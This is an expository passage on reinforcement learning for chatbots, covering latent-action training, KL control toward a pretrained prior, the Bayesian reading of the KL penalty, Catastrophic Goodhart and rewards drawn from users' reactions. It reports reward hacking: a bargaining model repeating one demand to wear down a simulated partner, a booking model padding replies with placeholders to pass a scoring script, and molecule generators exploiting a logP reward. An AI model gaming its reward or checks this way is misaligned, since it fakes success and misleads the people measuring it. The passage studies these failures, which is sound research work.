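Suppose the model samples a code and then a reply. The log-probability of the pair splits into one term for each part of the network:

$$\log p(x, z \mid c) = \log p_{\theta_e}(z \mid c) + \log p_{\theta_d}(x \mid z)$$

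The encoder's parameters θ_e appear only in the first term, and the decoder's parameters θ_d only in the second. If the decoder stays fixed, its term contributes nothing to the gradient, and REINFORCE needs only

$$\nabla_{\theta_e} J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} R_t\, \nabla_{\theta_e} \log p_{\theta_e}(z_t \mid c_t)\right]$$

The inner sum over words is gone, so credit is assigned to T codes instead of to every word of T replies. The reward still depends on the words the decoder samples, but training treats those words as part of the environment, like the partner's answers.

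Zhao and colleagues compared two kinds of code. A Gaussian code is a list of 200 real numbers. The encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each, the program samples from these distributions, and the resulting vector becomes the decoder's starting state. A categorical code consists of ten variables that each take one of 20 values. Its probability is the product of ten separate probabilities, so the log-probability in the gradient is a sum of ten terms:

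$$\log p(z \mid c) = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \log p(z_m \mid c)$$

Ten variables with 20 values each give 20¹⁰, or about 10¹³, combinations, so they can distinguish far more replies than seven acts can, although each decision is among only 20 options. The program looks up a learned vector for each value and either adds the ten vectors together or lets the decoder attend to them separately as it writes. Attending to them separately worked better on long replies that do several things at once, such as naming a train and offering to book it.

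### Two ways to learn the codes

Nobody labels the recorded replies with codes, so the model has to work them out in supervised training, before any reward. The standard approach adds a helper network q(z|x,c), which sees the actual reply x as well as the context and guesses which code would have produced it. Since the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms,

$$\log p(x \mid c) = \log \sum_z q(z \mid x, c)\, \frac{p(x \mid z)\, p(z \mid c)}{q(z \mid x, c)} \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x, c) \,\|\, p(z \mid c)\big)$$

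The right-hand side is the full objective. Raising it trains the decoder to reconstruct the reply from the helper's code and pulls the encoder and the helper towards the same codes.

This has a flaw in practice. In training, the decoder sees only codes from the helper, which has read the answer. In use, there is no answer to read, so the codes come from the encoder, and the decoder may not know what to do with them. Zhao and colleagues removed the helper by setting q equal to the encoder, which makes the KL term zero. They then added a mild penalty of another kind, and this gave their "lite" objective:

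$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{lite}} = \mathbb{E}_{p(z \mid c)}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(z \mid c) \,\|\, p(z)\big)$$

Here p(z) is a fixed distribution, uniform for categorical codes and standard normal for Gaussian ones, and β is 0.01. The penalty discourages the encoder from concentrating its probability on one code for each context.

In the negotiation task, training on the lite objective instead of the full one lowered the perplexity of models with categorical codes from 80.41 to 5.35. The penalty raised the reward after reinforcement learning from 4.23 to 7.27. An encoder that always picks the same code never tries the others, so reinforcement learning cannot reward them.

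### Tests on bargaining and booking

Zhao and colleagues tested LaRL on two datasets, neither of which is chat. One was the bargaining data from Lewis and colleagues, and the other was MultiWOZ, which has 10,438 dialogues about tasks such as finding a train. In the bargaining test, a simulated partner trained by imitation played the other side. The word-level model received one supervised update after every four reinforcement learning updates, while the latent model received no supervised updates.

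| Bargaining | Perplexity | Reward | Deals | Distinct replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words, before reinforcement learning | 5.23 | 3.75 | 59% | 109 |
| Latent actions, before | 5.35 | 2.65 | 41% | 58 |
| Words, after | 8.23 | 7.61 | 86% | 5 |
| Latent actions, after | 6.14 | 7.27 | 87% | 202 |

The word-level model earned slightly more than the latent model, 7.61 against 7.27, but it used only five different replies in all the test negotiations. It had learned that the simulated partner would eventually yield if it kept insisting on the hat and the ball. In one printed example, all in good English, it makes this demand three times in the same words, while the partner objects twice and then accepts. The latent model instead asked about preferences, made new offers and held out for the items it needed. Both scores come only from negotiations with the simulated partner. People walked away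 from stubborn bots in the experiments by Lewis and colleagues, so the word-level model would probably earn less with people.

The MultiWOZ experiments had no simulated user, so the program replied at each system turn of a recorded dialogue, and the recording then continued as if the program had given the original reply. The reward was the success rate, computed by a script that checked whether the replies had recommended something suitable and supplied all the information the user requested.

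| MultiWOZ | Perplexity | BLEU | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human replies | – | – | 82.3% |
| Words, before reinforcement learning | 3.98 | 18.9 | 60.96% |
| Latent actions, before | 4.05 | 19.1 | 57.36% |
| Words, after | 17.11 | 1.4 | 79.07% |
| Latent actions, after | 5.22 | 12.8 | 79.2% |

The two methods had equal success rates when scored by the script. But the word-level model had learned to exploit the script's check for placeholders by writing strings of them for train numbers, places and days, with hardly a sentence around them. The latent model gave a train's departure and arrival in a full sentence and offered to book it.

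The latent model's BLEU score still fell by a third. Some drop is expected, because a reply that gives more information than the human reply will match it less closely. BLEU cannot separate this effect from worse replies, and Zhao and colleagues did not ask people to rate the replies.

### Plotting reward against perplexity

A single reward figure would have ranked the word-level bargaining model first and made the two MultiWOZ models look equal. Zhao and colleagues proposed to plot the reward against how far the language had moved. At regular points i during reinforcement learning they recorded the model's perplexity on human replies, p_i, and its average reward, R_i. For any limit x on perplexity, the curve shows the best reward reached within it:

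$$y(x) = \max_{i:\; p_i < x} R_i$$

This is called the language constrained reward curve. A good model's curve rises steeply at the left, where perplexity is low. On MultiWOZ, the latent model reaches 79% with a perplexity limit of 6, while the word-level model needs a limit above 17 to reach its final 79%. Mixing in one supervised update per 100 reinforcement learning updates improved the word-level model's language but lowered the reward it could reach.

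Perplexity is an imperfect measure of language quality because it rises both when a model writes gibberish and when it writes good sentences that people in its situation would not have chosen. Lewis and colleagues made this point about their own results. The bargaining model with five fluent replies had a perplexity of 8.23, which reflects monotony more than bad English.

In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) proved a general version of the trade-off for reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer and earn a reward for a correct answer. They define drift as the average KL divergence of human language from the model. They show that for any limit on drift, some looser limit allows a higher maximum reward.

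The proof relies on the best possible policy giving all its probability to one answer. People sometimes give other answers, so the divergence is infinite even if the model writes flawless English. The theorem therefore applies to growing certainty as well as strange language, and it does not establish how much a given limit on drift reduces reward. In the translation experiment of Lee and colleagues, limiting drift raised the task score because training stops far short of the best possible policy and the limit also steers the search.

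### What a frozen decoder can and cannot do

Before reinforcement learning, the lite Gaussian model earned more in bargaining than the matching categorical one (4.48 against 2.67), but afterwards the best reward was higher with categorical codes (7.27 against 6.67). REINFORCE on Gaussian codes was also unstable, and the models often diverged. Zhao and colleagues suspect that this happens because a Gaussian code is a list of real numbers with no bounds. Reinforcement learning can push the code into a region that never occurred in supervised training, where the decoder's output is undefined.

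A categorical code cannot leave its range, because each variable takes one of 20 values whose vectors the model has learned. Most of the 10¹³ combinations cannot have occurred in a few thousand dialogues, so the decoder still has to handle new ones, but these are made up of learned vectors.

Freezing the decoder prevents the failures that motivated this work. Reinforcement learning can no longer change how codes become words, so it cannot lead the model to repeat "to me" or list placeholders. Credit for a good conversation also goes only to the choice of codes, not to the words that make each sentence grammatical.

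Keeping the decoder fixed also prevents reinforcement learning from improving the wording. If the decoder has learned from its data to phrase offers clumsily or to state falsehoods, the policy can only avoid the codes that produce such replies, and it cannot give a reply that no code produces. A fixed decoder protects the fluency of replies more than their meaning. A policy can still choose fluent replies for the wrong reasons, as the one trained by Xu and colleagues did when it kept changing the subject, and two bots that learned together could in principle use ordinary sentences as codewords. Bargaining points and a list of requested facts at least make it possible to check whether a fluent reply achieved its purpose. Other researchers tried latent actions in open-ended chat in the same year, but there the reward has to come from a judgement about the conversation itself.

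## Keeping a trained model close to its pretrained version with KL control (2017 onward)

KL control lets training change the whole network but penalizes the model for behaving differently from its pretrained version, whereas a frozen decoder rules out any change to a chatbot's wording. Developers keep a fixed copy of the pretrained model, called the prior, and subtract from the reward the KL divergence of the trained policy from that copy. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016), presented at a conference in 2017, applied the method to pretrained networks that wrote melodies and molecules. Researchers applied it to chatbots in 2019. The mathematics comes from control theory, the study of how best to steer a system, and is about a decade older than *Sequence Tutor*.

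### A price for interfering

In *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006), Todorov considered a system that moves between states at random, with fixed probabilities unless a controller changes them. The controller may change them in any way that doesn't make an impossible move possible. Each change adds a penalty equal to the KL divergence of the new probabilities from the old ones, on top of a penalty for each state the system visits.

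*Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) illustrates KL control with a fair coin, where heads costs 1 and tails costs nothing. Leaving the coin alone gives an average cost of 0.5. Forcing tails every time avoids that cost but adds a KL divergence from the fair coin of log 2 = 0.69. The total cost is lowest, at 0.38, when the probability of heads is 0.27. To find this probability, one multiplies each outcome's original probability by e to the power of minus its cost, which gives 0.5 × 0.37 = 0.18 for heads and 0.5 for tails, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

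Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, applied the same rule to whole sequences of moves and called such problems KL control. In one of their examples, a tower of four blocks has to move to the opposite side of a ring with four positions. The best controller moves the first block left or right with equal probability because both routes are equally good, whereas an ordinary planner would settle on one. Keeping both options suits text, where a message also has many good replies.

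In both cases the original probabilities describe what the system does by itself. *Approximate Inference and Stochastic Optimal Control* (Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar, 2010) allows any policy to serve as the reference instead. Its method solves the problem with one reference policy, uses the solution as the next reference, and repeats, with costs that never rise from one round to the next. The penalty therefore limits how far the policy moves in each round but not how far it moves in total. Jaques and colleagues adapted Ψ-learning, one of Rawlik and colleagues' algorithms, and used a pretrained network that never changes as the reference.

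### The penalty, token by token

Let τ be a reply, r(τ) its reward, p(τ) the probability that the prior gives it and q(τ) the probability that the trained model gives it. Training tries to maximise

$$L(q) = \frac{1}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[r(\tau)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q \,\|\, p\big)$$

The constant c controls the trade-off between reward and closeness to the prior. A larger c gives the reward less weight and keeps the model closer to the prior.

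Log-probabilities add up over the tokens of a reply, so with s_t for the conversation and the tokens so far, a_t for the next token and π for the trained policy, the objective becomes

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \left(\frac{r(s_t, a_t)}{c} + \log p(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right)\right]$$

The term log p rewards plausible words. A token lowers the reward by 0.69 if the prior gives it a probability of 0.5, and by 9.21 if the probability is 0.0001. The term −log π is larger for tokens that the policy makes improbable, so it rewards the policy for spreading its choices. Researchers had already used each term without the other. Lee and colleagues limited drift in translation with a language-model reward, which is a log p term, and Li, Kiseleva and de Rijke used an entropy bonus, which is a −log π term. When the two terms are added with equal weight, they cancel for a policy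 that has not moved from the prior.

### The best policy, with numbers

Suppose we multiply the prior probability of every reply by e to the power of its reward over c, and divide by the total Z so that the results add up to 1:

$$q^*(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/c}, \qquad Z = \sum_\tau p(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/c}$$

Taking logarithms gives r(τ)/c = log q*(τ) − log p(τ) + log Z. Putting this into the objective makes the two log p terms cancel:

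$$L(q) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[\log q^*(\tau) - \log q(\tau)\big] + \log Z = \log Z - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q \,\|\, q^*\big)$$

Since log Z does not depend on the trained model and a KL divergence is never negative, the maximum is log Z, and only q* reaches it.

Take a message with three possible replies. The first is dull, with a prior probability of 0.6999 and a reward of 0. The second is good, with a prior of 0.3 and a reward of 1. The third is gibberish that happens to exploit the reward formula, with a prior of 0.0001 and a reward of 3. Reinforcement learning without a penalty would end up giving the gibberish every time. With the penalty, the best policy depends on c:

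| | Dull | Good | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 69.99% | 30% | 0.01% |
| c = 2 | 58.6% | 41.4% | 0.04% |
| c = 0.5 | 23.7% | 75.0% | 1.4% |
| c = 0.25 | 2.1% | 49.1% | 48.8% |
| c = 0.2 | 0.2% | 12.0% | 87.9% |

At c = 2, the three weights are 0.6999, 0.3 × e^0.5 = 0.4946 and 0.0001 × e^1.5 = 0.00045, and Z is 1.195. This setting is safe but changes little, and the dull reply is still the most likely. At c = 0.5 the model is much better than the prior, but reducing c to 0.2 ruins it.

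The best policy produces the gibberish more often than the good reply when the gibberish's reward is higher by more than c × log(3,000) = 8.01c, where 3,000 is the ratio of their priors. At c = 2 the difference must exceed 16, but at c = 0.2 it only has to exceed 1.6. The result therefore depends on the size of the reward error relative to c. If the reward formula gave the gibberish 20 instead of 3, the best policy would produce it 65% of the time even at c = 2.

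The example also shows why −log π is needed. With only the reward and log p, at c = 2, the dull reply scores log 0.6999 = −0.36, the good one 0.5 − 1.20 = −0.70, and the gibberish 1.5 − 9.21 = −7.71. The best policy would always give the dull reply, which is worse than the prior. Adding −log π makes a reply less valuable the more often the model gives it, and at the optimum all three replies have the same value, log Z = 0.178.

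The prior also has to stay fixed. If developers trained at c = 2 and then used the result as the new prior, as Rawlik and colleagues' scheme does, each round would multiply the probabilities by e^(r/2) again. No single round would change the model much, but after ten rounds it would reach the last row of the table.

### Choosing one token at a time

A program cannot list all possible replies and reweight them. It has to know how good each next token is, counting everything that may follow, and Ψ(s, a) stands for that value. For the last token of a reply, Ψ is r/c + log p. Given the values in some state, the best policy maximises the average of Ψ − log π, and the algebra above shows that it is

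$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\Psi(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\Psi(s,a')}}$$

This is the softmax of the values, and the state is then worth log Σ exp Ψ. An earlier token's value includes the worth of the state it leads to, multiplied by the discount γ:

$$\Psi(s_t, a_t) = \frac{r(s_t, a_t)}{c} + \log p(a_t \mid s_t) + \gamma \log \sum_{a'} e^{\Psi(s_{t+1}, a')}$$

Ordinary Q-learning uses the same recursion, but with a maximum over next tokens instead of the logarithm of a sum. The maximum causes trouble when the estimates are noisy, because it tends to select tokens whose values are overestimated. Suppose every next token is really worth 0, but a token with a prior of 0.0001 has a mistaken estimate of 3. The maximum passes 3 back to the previous token, while the soft version passes back log(0.9999 + 0.0001 × e³) ≈ 0.002.

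With γ = 1, substituting the recursion into itself from the last token to the first gives exactly Z, and sampling tokens from the softmax reproduces q*. This fails when γ < 1. Todorov had the same difficulty, since an exponential change of variables makes his equations linear except in the discounted case. For example, suppose c is 1 and two opening words each have a prior of 0.5. After the first word, a continuation with a prior of 0.1 has a reward of 2, and all other continuations of either word have a reward of 0. The whole-reply optimum starts with the first word 62% of the time, but the recursion with γ = 0.5 does so only 56% of the time.

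In practice, researchers discounted later rewards, with a discount factor of 0.5 in the melody experiments and 0.95 in the molecule experiments. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) and *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to chatbots with a factor of 0.5 and c = 2. At 0.5 per token, a reward that arrives ten tokens later counts for about a thousandth of its value. So q* only approximately describes what the training in these experiments aimed at. Both chatbot papers also print the policy as exp Ψ, without the division that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the example with three replies, the printed rule would give values that add up to 1.195.

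### Melodies with rules

Jaques and colleagues first tested the method on music because networks trained on songs are known to write wandering melodies and repeat notes far too often, even though they predict the next note well. They trained a network on melodies from 30,000 songs and made three copies. One stayed fixed as the prior, and the other two learned the values, with one changing more slowly to keep the targets stable.

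The reward came from a textbook on melodic composition. It favoured staying in key, starting on the tonic (the home note of the key), resolving large leaps, and playing and repeating short motifs. Each excessively repeated note lost the model 100 points, while having a unique highest or lowest note earned only 3. Earlier work, including the 2016 chatbot, had used pretraining to get reinforcement learning started and then let the training overwrite it, which makes sense only if the reward covers everything that matters. Jaques and colleagues instead treated both the pretraining songs and the rules as imperfect guides to good music.

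They compared three versions. Ψ-learning follows the recursion above. G-learning learns only what the reward adds to log p and multiplies by the prior's probabilities when choosing a note. The Q version adds log p to the reward but leaves out −log π during training, and then samples from the softmax of the learned values. The table covers 100,000 melodies from each model.

| | Pretrained | Q | Ψ | G |
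|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes in excessive repeats | 63.3% | 0.0% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Notes outside the key | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 28.7% |
| Large leaps resolved | 77.2% | 91.1% | 90.0% | 52.2% |
| Melodies starting on the tonic | 0.9% | 28.8% | 28.7% | 0.0% |
| Notes in a motif | 5.9% | 75.7% | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Melodies with a single highest note | 64.7% | 56.4% | 59.4% | 37.1% |

The Q and Ψ versions learned most of the rules, though the small reward for a single highest note had no visible effect. They also kept some of what the pretrained network had learned from the songs. For comparison, Jaques and colleagues trained a model from the same pretrained network on the rules alone. Its notes had an average log-probability of −3.65 under the prior, or a probability of 0.026 per note, the same as picking at random among the 38 possible actions. All three versions with a prior stayed above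 this level through three million training steps.

In a listening test, people preferred the melodies of all three versions to those of the pretrained network, and the Q and Ψ melodies to those of G. G had stayed closest to the prior, so staying closer did not produce better music. The test is good evidence that rules plus a prior beat imitation, but it did not include the model trained on rules alone, so it does not show how much of the preference came from the prior. It also does not show a benefit from the −log π term, since Q and Ψ did equally well. Those two methods are similar by construction. For a single choice, the softmax of r/c + log p is already the optimal policy, and the methods differ only in how they value later notes.

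### Molecules, and exploits that look normal

The second test used molecules written as strings of characters, with "C" for carbon and "N" for nitrogen. Only 30.3% of the pretrained network's strings described a valid molecule. The reward combined validity with three measures of a promising drug: how readily the molecule dissolves in fat compared with water (logP), how easy it is to make, and a general score for drug-likeness.

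The model could exploit this reward by writing "N" over and over, or a long row of carbons, which has an extremely high logP. Jaques and colleagues added penalties for strings shorter than any in the training data and for longer runs of carbon. With these penalties, Ψ-learning with c = 2.85 raised the share of valid strings to 35.8% and the average logP from 2.07 to 4.21. But drug-likeness, which was also part of the reward, fell from 0.678 to 0.417, because the model wrote simpler molecules with more carbon. Simple strings are more likely to be valid and score well on the other measures. The KL penalty could do little to prevent this, because carbon is the most common character in the data and the prior already gives it a high probability.

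The same would happen in conversation. A reward for questions would encourage a chatbot to end every turn with "How about you?", a sentence that is likely under a prior trained by imitation. The KL penalty strongly discourages incoherent text but does little to prevent fluent, meaningless replies like this one.

The KL penalty is also small for a policy that always gives the same reply, as long as that reply is likely under the prior. In the three-reply example, the penalty is log(1/0.3) = 1.20 for always giving the good reply, 0.36 for always giving the dull one, and 9.21 for always giving the gibberish. A policy can therefore lose much of its variety without a large penalty, and the 2020 chatbots trained this way were still more repetitive than their prior. The divergence in Sullivan and Koller's theorem on drift runs in the other direction, from human language to the model, and is far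 more sensitive to lost variety.

### The prior's faults and the choice of c

The optimal policy builds on the prior, so it inherits the prior's flaws. In the example, the dull reply still came up 58.6% of the time at c = 2. The melodies from G-learning kept runs of repeated notes, short enough to escape the rule against excessive repetition, and Jaques and colleagues attribute these to the prior's strong tendency to repeat notes. A pretrained chatbot that answers "I don't know" too often will need a strong reward to stop, but a strong reward also makes the KL penalty less effective at keeping the model close to the prior.

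KL control also suppresses good replies that are rare. If the third reply in the example were unusually witty instead of gibberish, with the same prior of 0.0001 and the same reward of 3, the model would still give it only 0.04% of the time at c = 2. The calculation uses only the probability and the reward, so it cannot distinguish a brilliant reply from an exploit when both values are the same.

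The developers must still choose c, and the right value depends on the scale of the reward, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving c. A value that works in one project therefore may not work in another. Jaques and colleagues tried several values for the melodies and picked 0.5 because they thought it sounded best. A larger c kept the melodies closer to the songs, but they liked those melodies less. Their choice of c reflected human taste, which the rules had left out. This worked for melodies that the developers could listen to, but it would be harder for a chatbot that talks with thousands of strangers.

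An explicit penalty may not be the only way to get the benefit. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that it often changes little compared with simply stopping training once the model has moved a chosen distance from its pretrained version. It cites a finding that, at the same KL distance, a model trained with the penalty scores higher on the reward being optimised but does no better at what people wanted. On that evidence, the distance limit protects the model, while the penalty mostly helps training find the most efficient way to raise an imperfect score within that limit.

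### The penalty as a Bayesian update

Researchers later used the same objective to train large language models on human preferences, often without much explanation of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) offered an explanation in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Without the penalty, they argue, the best policy gives all its probability to the highest-scoring text, which they call distribution collapse. This would happen even if the reward measured human preferences perfectly, and nobody would want a language model that could produce only the single best sentence.

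With the penalty, the formula for q* has the form of Bayes' rule, with the pretrained model as the prior belief about what to say, exp(r/c) as the evidence, and q* as the updated belief. In the three-reply example at c = 2, the prior odds of the good reply against the dull one are 0.3 to 0.6999, or 0.43. Multiplying by the evidence ratio, e^0.5 = 1.65, gives updated odds of 0.71, which matches 41.4% against 58.6%. The reward counts as nearly certain evidence when c is small and as weak evidence when c is large.

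On this view, developers decide separately which distribution they want and how to get close to it. For a chatbot that never swears, they can multiply the prior by 0 for replies with a swear word and by 1 for all others, then rescale, instead of putting a reward in an exponent. Clean replies keep their relative probabilities. Developers can sample from this distribution without reinforcement learning or any other training by discarding replies that contain swear words. Korbak and colleagues also doubt that reinforcement learning is the right framework, because it degenerates without the KL term, while other methods that minimise a divergence work well without maximising a reward.

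The mathematics is not in dispute. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), a paper on simulating reinforcement learning for black-box agents, proves the equivalence again for an agent's whole sequence of states and notes that it was already known in the control literature. It is less clear how much the Bayesian reading adds. Korbak and colleagues admit that it gives little help in choosing c and does not yet explain why, in one large experiment, the reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training.

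The formula for q* gives a partial explanation. If the rewards of the prior's replies follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, multiplying the prior by exp(r/c) shifts the average reward by m and leaves the spread unchanged. The KL divergence between the two distributions is then m²/(2σ²), so m = σ√(2 KL), and the shift grows with the square root of the KL divergence. This describes the best policy for each value of c, but a model in the middle of training may not follow the same curve.

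### When the reward error has no practical limit

The Bayesian reading takes the reward as given, but the reward formulas in the chatbot experiments were wrong in ways nobody had foreseen. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that for some kinds of error no c is high enough, although the three-reply example suggests that c only needs to be high enough for the largest error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

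The reward can be written as U = V + X, where V is the true quality of a reply and X is the error. The effect of a KL penalty depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any decaying exponential as t grows. Financial returns are a heavy-tailed example, while the normal distribution is light-tailed.

Suppose a model's only change is to raise the probability of replies with a reward above t until they make up a fraction 10/t of its output. The average reward then rises by at least about 10, whatever t is. The next table gives the resulting KL divergence from the prior when the chance of a reward above t under the prior is 1/t³, which is heavy-tailed, and when it is e^(−t), which is not.

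| Threshold t | Share of replies above t | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the KL divergence from the prior falls towards zero as the threshold rises. The resulting model answers normally 99.99% of the time and gives a reply with an enormous score once in 10,000. Its average reward is excellent and it has hardly moved from the prior, but its users get the same quality as before. In the derivation above, Z is the average of e^(r/c) under the prior. For a heavy-tailed reward, that average is infinite for every c, so no best policy exists.

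Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, loosening the penalty raises true quality without bound. Which case applies to real rewards is an empirical question, though strictly speaking no reward over a finite set of texts is heavy-tailed. They tested two open reward models, which are networks that score text according to human preferences. The scores of ordinary generated text looked roughly normally distributed, though one test on random tokens was ambiguous.

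They also searched for strings that one of the models scored too highly. The best one they found was so improbable under Llama 7B-chat that using it for 1% of replies would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. A KL penalty guards very well against that kind of gibberish, whose prior probability is far below 0.0001. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings.

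This is puzzling because training against light-tailed reward models does eventually make the output worse. Kwa and colleagues think the independence assumption fails. In their example, quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward is exactly right except for replies of middling quality, between −1 and 1, where its errors have a standard deviation of 2. The highest scores then come almost entirely from overrated middling replies, and average quality does not exceed 1, however high a score is required. (They print the limit as 0, but these distributions give 1.) Every tail in the example is light, so a test for heavy tails would not have detected the problem.

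Developers can rule out the heavy-tailed case by capping the reward, which makes Z finite, but this can distort the goal. Kwa and colleagues mention a stock-trading program rewarded for profit. With capped rewards, it has no more incentive to avoid a huge loss than a moderate one. Tightly limiting the KL divergence doesn't solve the problem either. They expect that when training holds the divergence at a fixed target, a model that has learned to exploit the reward will let its ordinary replies get worse so that its rare exploits can be more extreme.

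## Reading reward from how users respond (2018–2020)

KL control limits how far training can pull a chatbot away from ordinary language, but developers still have to choose a good reward. In open conversation, the user is the obvious judge. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) put its chatbots on a website with upvote and downvote buttons beside each reply and told users to press them, but users seldom did. In 2019, Jaques and colleagues found that votes were even rarer than laughter. They gave this as the reason a bot trained on votes did worse than one trained on the sentiment of users' replies.

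The tone and length of a user's message are partly a reaction to what the chatbot just said. Implicit rewards turn that reaction into a number, so the user doesn't have to rate anything. MILABOT's developers had already done this crudely in 2017, when they set the reward to zero if the user's reply was negative. Developers can also compute a new implicit reward from old conversations, but they can't collect votes retroactively.

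### Time spent talking

The simplest signal is whether the user keeps talking. XiaoIce, a Microsoft chatbot launched in China in 2014, had reached 660 million users by 2018. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) measured its success by the average number of conversation-turns per session (CPS). The paper described the conversation as a Markov decision process with expected CPS as the reward. In practice, the developers did most of the optimisation by trying out changes on live users and keeping what worked. Triggers, some of them simple keyword rules, chose among XiaoIce's skills.

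XiaoIce's average CPS rose from 5 in the first version to 23 in the fourth, and stayed there through the sixth. Zhou and colleagues compare this with 1 to 3 for digital assistants, 14.6 for the Alexa chatbots and 9 for conversations between people in their own study. CPS is an odd measure of how good a chatbot is to talk to, since XiaoIce scores more than twice as high as people do.

Zhou and colleagues knew that developers could game conversation-turns per session (CPS). A bland reply such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?" can lengthen a conversation, and a skill that quickly does what the user asked will shorten it. They therefore averaged CPS over one to six months and also tracked the number of active users, arguing that few people return to a bland chatbot.

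Averaging over a long period doesn't solve the problem by itself. Suppose 100 people have sessions of 10 turns each, and then a change permanently drives away 80 of them while the other 20 start having sessions of 30 turns. The average per session triples, and the loss shows up only in the number of active users. The opposite happened when XiaoIce's developers tested a module that detects the user's emotions and adapts the reply. CPS did not change significantly, but active users in the test rose from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months.

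The longest text conversation in the logs lasted 29 hours and 33 minutes and had 7,151 turns. Zhou and colleagues checked that the user was a person, and they set a 30-minute timeout on sessions to protect users' health. A program trained to maximise CPS would have received its highest reward for that conversation.

### Whether the last reply pleased the user

CPS gives one number for a whole session, but a user's reaction can also be used to score a single reply. Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, built a chatbot that estimates the user's satisfaction at every turn. Crowd workers talked to an early version and rated each reply from 1 to 5. The researchers labelled a 1 as dissatisfied and 3 to 5 as satisfied, and dropped the 2s to separate the two classes more clearly. They then trained a classifier on the conversation, including the user's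 answer to the reply, because an answer like "What are you talking about?" is much stronger evidence of dissatisfaction than the reply itself.

They compared this with two other ways of spotting a bad reply. One flagged a reply when the chatbot's confidence in it was low, and the other searched the user's answer for hand-written patterns of complaint. In the table, precision is the share of flagged replies that were bad, recall is the share of bad replies that the method caught, and F1 combines the two.

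| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's own uncertainty | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| Hand-written patterns | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Classifier, 1,000 examples | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Classifier, 40,000 examples | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.90 |

The uncertainty method had to flag most of the good replies to catch nearly every bad one. The patterns were usually right when they flagged a complaint, but they missed almost three quarters of the complaints, so people evidently express dissatisfaction in many ways.

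When the estimated satisfaction was above 0.5, the user's own message became a new example for the chatbot to imitate. Below that, the chatbot said "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?" and later trained to predict the user's answer, much like the forward prediction in the earlier film-question experiment. Hancock and colleagues tested how often the chatbot could pick a person's actual reply out of 20 candidates. The new data raised accuracy from 30.3% to 39.7% when the chatbot started with 20,000 human examples, but only from 44.7% to 46.3% when it started with 131,000.

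The signal only determined how each piece of data was used, so none of this was reinforcement learning. Hancock and colleagues also tried something closer to a reward by training the chatbot on its own replies that had seemed to satisfy the user. Accuracy fell from 44.7% to 40.4%, slightly above the 39.0% from training on its replies unfiltered. The test favours human text because the correct answer is always written by a person. Still, the result suggests that a reply that doesn't annoy the user can be a poor training example.

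Shin, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *HappyBot*, did use the reaction as a reward, but predicted it instead of waiting for it. They first trained a classifier to label the sentiment of a message, which it did with about 91% accuracy. They then trained a second network to read a user's message and the chatbot's reply and predict the sentiment of the user's next message. This is much harder, and it was right about 71% of the time. During training the chatbot sampled a reply, the second network scored it, and the score became the reward for REINFORCE. To keep the text readable, they mixed this with ordinary imitation:

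$$L = \lambda L_{\text{RL}} + (1 - \lambda) L_{\text{MLE}}$$

For comparison, the researchers trained another chatbot the same way but rewarded it for the sentiment of its own reply. Three crowd workers rated each system's replies in 50 conversations on a scale of 1 to 5.

| | Empathy | Relevance | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.01 | 3.17 | 2.97 |
| Reward for the bot's own sentiment | 3.18 | 3.19 | 3.14 |
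| Reward for the user's predicted sentiment | 3.33 | 3.59 | 3.33 |
| Human replies | 3.65 | 3.75 | 3.72 |

In one conversation, a user described freezing when it was their turn on a roller coaster. The chatbot rewarded for its own sentiment answered "That sounds like a lot of fun!", while the other answered "Oh wow! I bet you were scared." Rewarding cheerful text produces it even when it doesn't suit the conversation. The ratings are weaker evidence. If individual ratings vary by about one point, the other chatbot's lead of 0.15 in empathy over the own-sentiment chatbot could easily be due to chance, but its lead of 0.41 in relevance probably is not.

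### Many signals in one score

*Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems* (Ghandeharioun, Shen and colleagues at MIT, 2019) combined many such signals to predict how people would rate a chatbot. People talked to 12 bots for at least three turns and rated each from 1 to 7 on quality and four other scales, giving 565 ratings. In the best conversations, users wrote more and sounded more positive, and many users left soon after a negative message.

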